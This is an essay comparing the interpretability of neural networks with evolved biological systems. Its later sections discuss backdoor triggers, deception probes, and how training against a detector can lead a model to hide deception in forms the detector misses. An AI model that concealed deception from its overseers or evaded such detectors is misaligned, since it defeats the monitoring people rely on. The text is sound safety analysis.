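Biology shows that selection for performance can produce systems that are very hard to interpret. It is a weaker guide to how hard trained networks will be to interpret, because organisms have had to resist parasites and because researchers can do experiments on a network that they can't do on an animal.

Natural selection keeps changes that help an organism survive and reproduce. Like gradient descent, it doesn't favor changes that only make the result easier to understand. Biologists still can't explain most of how a brain works, although nobody designed brains to be confusing.

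### An evolved circuit

One experiment isolates this effect because it used artificial evolution with no opponent. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip whose cells software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of 100 cells. The cells had to output 5 volts for one of two tones (1 kHz and 10 kHz) and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock for timing the tones, and each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

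Thompson started with 50 random strings and tried each one on the real chip. The score depended only on the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring, which combined parts of their parents' strings and had 2.7 random changes on average. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

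To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that did not hurt performance. This left only 32 cells, a few of which had no connected path to the output. Fixing the function output of one such cell severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell used that output. Thompson suspected an interaction through the power supply or an electromagnetic effect between neighbours, but did not establish which. Fixing some other cells one at a time had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, but fixing them all together did noticeable damage. Ablating parts of a language model one at a time can likewise miss parts whose combined effect is noticeable.

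The circuit worked over the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady at 23.5°C and at 43°C. When Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance there.

A neural network is a list of arithmetic operations, so its parts affect each other only through weights and activations that a reader can inspect, and not through a power supply. But Thompson's explanation for the circuit's tangled layout partly applies to networks too. Human designers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at each level, because otherwise they could not work out what the system would do. Artificial evolution needs no such restrictions, and Thompson's encoding did not favour modules. Gradient descent doesn't need them either, although engineers impose some structure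 by dividing a network into layers and attention heads.

### Different parts, same function

Redundancy is also common in organisms. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, 61 three-letter DNA sequences encode only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy occurs at every level from genes to populations, and that natural selection inevitably produces it.

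Biologists have deleted nearly every gene in baker's yeast, one at a time, and about four fifths of the deletions leave cells that still grow in a rich medium. But most of these deletions slow growth under some other condition, such as the presence of a drug. When a deletion has no visible effect, another gene may have taken over, or the experiment may not have created the conditions in which the gene matters. Ablations in language models have the same ambiguity, particularly when researchers study one narrow task.

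Degeneracy can also make the details of a mechanism differ between individuals. A small circuit of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) describes two computer models of this circuit that produce the same rhythm with completely different ion channel and synapse properties. Recordings from real animals confirmed that the rhythm stays the same while the underlying properties vary. A description of which neurons set the pace and which follow would fit different animals, even though an exact account of one animal's channels would not.

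### Neurons that respond to mixtures

The closest biological counterpart to a polysemantic neuron is a neuron with mixed selectivity, which responds to combinations of several aspects of a task. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) studied such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. Each neuron's responses looked disordered on their own, but the researchers could decode each aspect of the task from the whole population, even after they removed each individual neuron's selectivity for that aspect.

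Mixing also lets later neurons compute more. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and a later neuron should respond when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ does this, because the sum would have to rise with each input on its own and return to zero when both are 1. If another neuron responds to the combination $xy$, the weighted sum

$$x + y - 2xy$$

gives the right answer in all four cases. Rigotti and colleagues found that the monkeys' neural activity had this kind of variety when they performed the task correctly, and lost much of it when they made errors.

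This resembles superposition, but the explanation is nearly the opposite. In superposition, features share neurons because there are more features than dimensions, whereas in the prefrontal cortex, mixing a few task variables in many different ways adds dimensions. The monkey results therefore support the general point that single neurons can be a poor unit of explanation, but they are not evidence that brains or networks store more features than they have dimensions.

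Neural codes that mix several variables in the same neurons can also make some information easier to read. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) points out that such codes allow simple linear classifiers to read complex patterns, with little interference between variables. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found both single-role and mixed neurons in monkeys comparing numbers. The monkeys' decision of "same" or "different" occupied a small part of the activation space, and the readout of that decision worked for pairs of numbers it had not been fitted to.

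### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Nobody fully understands a monkey's brain, so it is hard to judge whether the methods neuroscientists use to study it work. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried these methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which has 3,510 switching transistors, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

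Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which the games happen to use differently, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not specialized for that game.

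| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling single transistors | 186 needed for only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relating activity to screen brightness | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five tuned transistors examined have no direct role in setting it |
| Inferring influence from timing | Some correct links between regions | It missed that the accumulator affects the registers in Pitfall |
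| Reducing all activity to six components | Components matching the clock and the read-write signal | These signals explain little about how the chip computes |

Interpretability uses methods similar to Jonas and Kording's, such as ablation, labelling neurons by the inputs that activate them, and learning a dictionary of components. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of a microprocessor, its full wiring diagram and a deterministic simulation they could alter at will. They concluded that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain, and that the problem was the approaches. This weakens the case that having all of a network's weights is nearly the same as understanding it.

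But the experiment also weakens the case for the reply. Undergraduates learn how the processor works, so the failure of a set of methods to explain a system is poor evidence that it can't be understood. Likewise, when interpretability tools leave most of a language model unexplained, the cause may be the limits of the tools more than the opacity of the model.

The setup was also harder than it had to be. Jonas and Kording ran whole games instead of simpler custom programs, because neuroscientists usually can't isolate a single computation in an animal. They also simulated only the start of each game, because their simulator was too slow to run for long. They say the results would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, or had known that processors contain adders and searched for them. Someone studying a neural network can choose its inputs in this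 way, and researchers who trace circuits already do.

The most important question is whether there is a simple structure to find. The chip has a short description in terms of registers, adders and instructions because its designers built it that way. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that Hodgkin and Huxley gave a reasonably satisfying account of a single neuron, but that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole has a similar hierarchy. Nobody knows whether large neural networks have one either.

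### When modules evolve

Some parts of evolved systems are less tangled than others. Biologists have worked out the genetic code, the electrical impulse of a neuron and much of the pyloric circuit. They have also found that the same small wiring patterns recur in the networks of genes that regulate one another. In one pattern, a gene switches on a second gene, and a third responds only when both are active, which can filter out brief signals. Because these patterns recur, understanding one makes the rest of the network easier to understand.

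Kashtan and Alon asked in 2005 when selection produces modules, meaning nearly independent parts with separate functions. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) summarises their result. Simulated networks that evolved towards a constant goal usually became non-modular. Even networks that started out modular soon gained connections that improved performance and blurred the modules. When the goal kept changing but reused the same sub-goals in new combinations, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal.

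For example, the goal might alternate between these two:

- exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, **and** exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true;
- exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, **or** exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true.

When the goal switches, a network with a separate part for each "exactly one" test has to change only the last step, while a tangled network may have to change much more. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that switching goals in this way can also greatly speed up evolution, and they use a simple mathematical model to give a possible explanation.

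Modules can also arise without changing goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), they arose when a gene network had to produce new patterns of activity under some conditions while preserving old ones under others. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) found that adding a second required pattern raised an average modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46, and that the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

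The evidence from living things is less settled. The 2007 work reported that bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) could not confirm this with newer data.

Training a language model partly resembles the conditions that favour modules. A model must handle French mortgage questions, English mortgage questions and French poetry with the same weights, so a reusable part for French could be useful. However, training usually mixes these tasks instead of switching between them, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once. The simulations give a reason to expect some reusable parts, but not a whole network that divides neatly into modules.

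### Parasites and injuries

The analogy between organisms and trained networks has a flaw that favours optimists about interpretability, because organisms have adversaries. Some parasites manipulate their hosts, such as the fungi that make infected ants climb plants and clamp on before they die, which helps the fungus spread. If an animal's behaviour depended on one simple signal, a parasite that evolved to produce the signal could control the animal. Selection can therefore favour controls that are hard to hijack, and some of the complexity in organisms may be a defence rather than a by-product. Nothing in honest training selects for this kind of opacity.

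Edelman and Gally's two standard examples of degeneracy are the immune system and the genetic code. The immune system is the part of the body that most obviously faces opponents. The code's redundancy, however, does not keep viruses out, because they use the same code as their hosts.

It is hard to say how much of biological opacity comes from defence. Brains remain easy to manipulate in some ways, as addictive drugs show. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated hosts evolving against parasites that gain by resembling them, as cuckoos do. The points at which a mutation could greatly change a host's traits were spread across its gene network and kept moving, and modularity did not increase under any settings the researchers tried. But their model also differed in several other ways from models that do produce modules, so the parasites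 may not be the reason modularity didn't increase.

Organisms must also survive injury, which favours redundant parts. Nothing damages a network's weights while it is in use, although dropout similarly favours redundancy during training. Thompson's circuit is therefore better evidence for incidental opacity than any animal, because it evolved without parasites or injury and was still hard to explain.

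### Copies, recordings and reruns

A biologist usually records a small fraction of a brain's neurons, in an animal that is never in exactly the same state twice. Jonas and Kording describe most neural datasets as recordings of hundreds of cells over tens of minutes. A researcher studying a trained network can record every activation, repeat the run exactly, or change one number and run it again. Many groups can also study identical copies of the network.

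Biologists have had a full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs. A trained network's weights and activation functions specify both.

Researchers can also rerun a network's training. They can save the weights at every stage, change the data or the starting point, and see whether the same structure returns. Biologists can do this only for fast-breeding organisms and short stretches of evolution. Testing a proposed mechanism might take years in an animal but can take an afternoon in a network, so the slow progress of neuroscience is a poor guide to how quickly interpretability will advance.

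These advantages make it much easier to test an idea, but someone still has to think of it. Jonas and Kording could repeat any experiment on their chip as often as they liked, but none of their methods led them to look for an adder.

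## What does the absence of an adversary still give the reader?

Someone reading an ordinarily trained network has four advantages over the victim of a planted backdoor. The network doesn't change to evade the reading method, the developer has the training data and can save copies of the weights during training, separately trained networks may learn similar things, and developers can train networks to be easier to read. These advantages make it easier to improve a method and to check an explanation, but they don't let the reader rule out a disposition. The first advantage also disappears if developers train a network against a detector.

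### Tools that stay useful

Suppose a reader's tools have correctly explained 99% of the features in the bank's model. If the tools missed the other 1% at random, a trigger for leaking customers' details would have a 1 in 100 chance of being among the missed features. An adversary who knew the tools would always plant the trigger among the features they miss. In an honestly trained network, the chance is somewhere in between, because the tools miss rare features most often and a trigger is probably rare.

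The reader can also correct a tool without the network reacting. For example, Kumar's deception probes failed on unfamiliar styles of answer, and adding more styles to the training data largely fixed the problem. An opponent could have prepared for that correction.

The reader still has to notice each error. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that superposition and the errors of the best current tools rule out very confident conclusions, even if models can't deliberately hide their thoughts.

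### The training record

A developer can search the training data to see how often a suspicious kind of message occurred. If it never occurred, training can't have directly rewarded the model for responding to it.

Saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, also help the developer find when a behaviour began. Suppose the bank's model has started to answer French complaints rudely, and the developer has 1,000 checkpoints evenly spaced through training. If the rudeness stayed once it appeared, the developer can find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which it began with about 10 tests. With 100 million training texts, that leaves about 100,000 to examine.

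This only works for behaviour that the developer can already produce. A leak looks absent at every checkpoint if nobody has found the message that triggers it. The training data may also contain no sign of the problem, as with Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032, or a leak caused by interference between harmless features. A bank that buys a finished model may receive neither the data nor the checkpoints.

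### Training a network to be readable

Developers can also change what training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which makes it hard for a concept to spread over many neurons.

The models learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activations so that about a quarter were nonzero at each point.

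To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance on its task.

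The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

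Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, which suggests two ways to make it fail. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can make a flat list look nested. Both methods caused errors in the full model. The explanation therefore predicted failures on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it, which is the kind of help someone looking for a disposition needs. But the channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other components that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data for the task.

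Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse models without choosing tasks. They switched off one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a speech verb". To score a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid:

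$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the model's ordinary loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ its loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ its loss when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. If these losses are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, if restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply reversed at most a quarter of the increase in loss, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of sampled weights with a passing rule.

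| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strictest column. By either measure, sparse training helps a lot, but most nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The table also shows the value of the training data, since repeated tests on fresh text of the same kind eliminated nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models.

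Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. The H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the parts of the chip that suit scattered ones. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

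Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on important topics such as deception, which would take less computation than explaining everything.

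### Do separate networks learn the same things?

If different networks learn the same features and circuits, a reader can study a small or sparse model and know what to look for in a large one. An adversary could remove this advantage by scrambling each copy differently.

Gao and colleagues found some evidence of recurrence. The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they average over the text in a similar way. Sparse and dense models also tended to do badly on the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models with different random starting weights. The correlation is weaker evidence, because some tokens, such as an arbitrary variable name, are hard for any model to predict.

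Results with autoencoders are mixed, since two runs on the same network can learn different latents while recovering similar groups of directions. This disagreement comes from the tool, and it makes comparisons between networks harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues call it plausible that the same circuit patterns recur in sparse and dense models of every size. But recurrence would help mostly with common computations, because a disposition that arose from one network's accidental interference would have no counterpart in other networks.

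### Does readability have to cost performance?

The boldest optimists base their argument on brain research. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and in 1963 Robert Heath showed similar results in people. These researchers had crude instruments, and evolution did nothing to make brains understandable. From this, the optimists infer that capable systems that people can interpret are easy to find, and that developers who aim for them should do better than evolution did. They add that the parts of a network have to use one another's signals while all of them are still changing, which may push training towards representations that are easy to read.

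The brain results show that people can influence a system without understanding much of it. Knowing that a current acts as a reward isn't enough to predict what the animal will do tomorrow. A signal that later layers can use need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

*Interpretability isn't Free*, a post responding to Anthropic's attempt to make neurons more readable, argues that readability should reduce performance if a model's size and architecture stay the same. Training has already shown that it is useful to store more concepts than there are neurons, so giving each neuron a single meaning would discard useful concepts unless the model were made larger. The inefficiency of sparse models is consistent with this argument, though current hardware and training methods account for part of that inefficiency. The post presents the argument as informal and tentative. A commenter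 suggested that readability might not reduce performance if modules with clear interfaces helped training avoid poor solutions.

### Are there concepts that people can't understand?

Reading a network also fails if it uses concepts that no person could grasp, even though nobody chose them to be confusing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these alien concepts. A concept is alien only if nobody can translate it, so unfamiliar concepts that good teaching could make understandable don't count. The bank's model might judge fraud by a pattern across hundreds of details that has no name and that no explanation would make clearer.

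Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of that intelligence's important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they leave it to others to define the kind of intelligence the principle covers. They claim that interpretability research can't succeed unless some version holds. This is a stronger requirement than ARC's bets, which don't need a person to understand the explanation.

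Even the weak form wouldn't rule out a disposition. If people understood 95% of the important behaviour, the disposition could still be in the other 5%.

### Can reading internals rule out deception?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

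Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that detailed explanations can achieve this. Their AI Frontiers commentary, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. A summary that short has to leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can already use to make models more honest or harder to attack.

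Their argument is strong against a short account of a whole model but weaker against an answer to a narrow question, since the string-closing circuit can be described in a paragraph. Like a linear probe, their alternative usually requires the reader to know which concept to look for.

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reaches a less negative conclusion. He thinks no current approach, whether it reads a model's internals or tests its behaviour, will reliably make a superintelligent system safe. He suggests "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. One of his reasons is that absence is very hard to prove. A reader who finds no circuit for deception may have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

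In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reader proposed running only the part of the model that people understand. If this worked, a hidden circuit in the rest of the model could do no harm. One commenter replied that the understood part may do more than its labels describe, because the exact strength of a signal can carry information that the explanation leaves out. Another knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

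Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence, because it may fail in different cases from behavioural tests. If each of two checks misses 10% of deceptive models and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If the same models fool both checks, the second catches none that the first missed. Independence is more plausible when nothing is trying to defeat both checks. In December 2025 he said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it can test on current ones.

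### When training gives a network something to hide

The optimists' premise that ordinary training gains nothing from concealment fails if developers use a detector's verdict as part of the training signal. Suppose the bank's developer penalises the model whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its activations. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by staying deceptive in a form the detector doesn't recognise. Gradient descent favours any small change that lowers the total loss, so it can lead to either. If deception also helps the model on its main task, hiding it keeps that benefit and removes the penalty, so training rewards concealment even though the developer is honest and nobody holds a secret key.

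How often this would happen depends on the detector. If the detector responds to something the deception requires, becoming honest may be the easier change. If it responds to a side effect, as several of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested seemed to, the model can lose the side effect and still deceive.

Choosing between finished models has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are deceptive and a detector catches 18 of them. Discarding the 18 leaves 82 models, 2 of them deceptive, so the developer is better off. But the detector misses those 2, so running it again gives no further reassurance.

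Training for readability can also hide computation. Anthropic tried this kind of training with an activation function called the softmax linear unit, which made some features line up with single neurons. Anthropic suspected that many other features, essential to the model's performance, had become harder to study. Someone who looked only at those neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything. The writer Gwern Branwen worried that such methods might in general reward models for looking simple on the surface while the important computation happened elsewhere. Sparse weights are less exposed to this problem because the limit applies throughout the network, and Gao and colleagues measured circuit size only after training. Still, in the more complex tasks, concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

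Companies already train models to sound friendly, and one commenter on Nanda's post argued that a model's internals may for this reason be more trustworthy than its words. Developers can preserve that advantage by keeping some detectors out of both training and model selection. This works only if the held-out detectors rely on different signs from the detectors used in training, because a model that learns to avoid one sign will escape every detector that depends on it.
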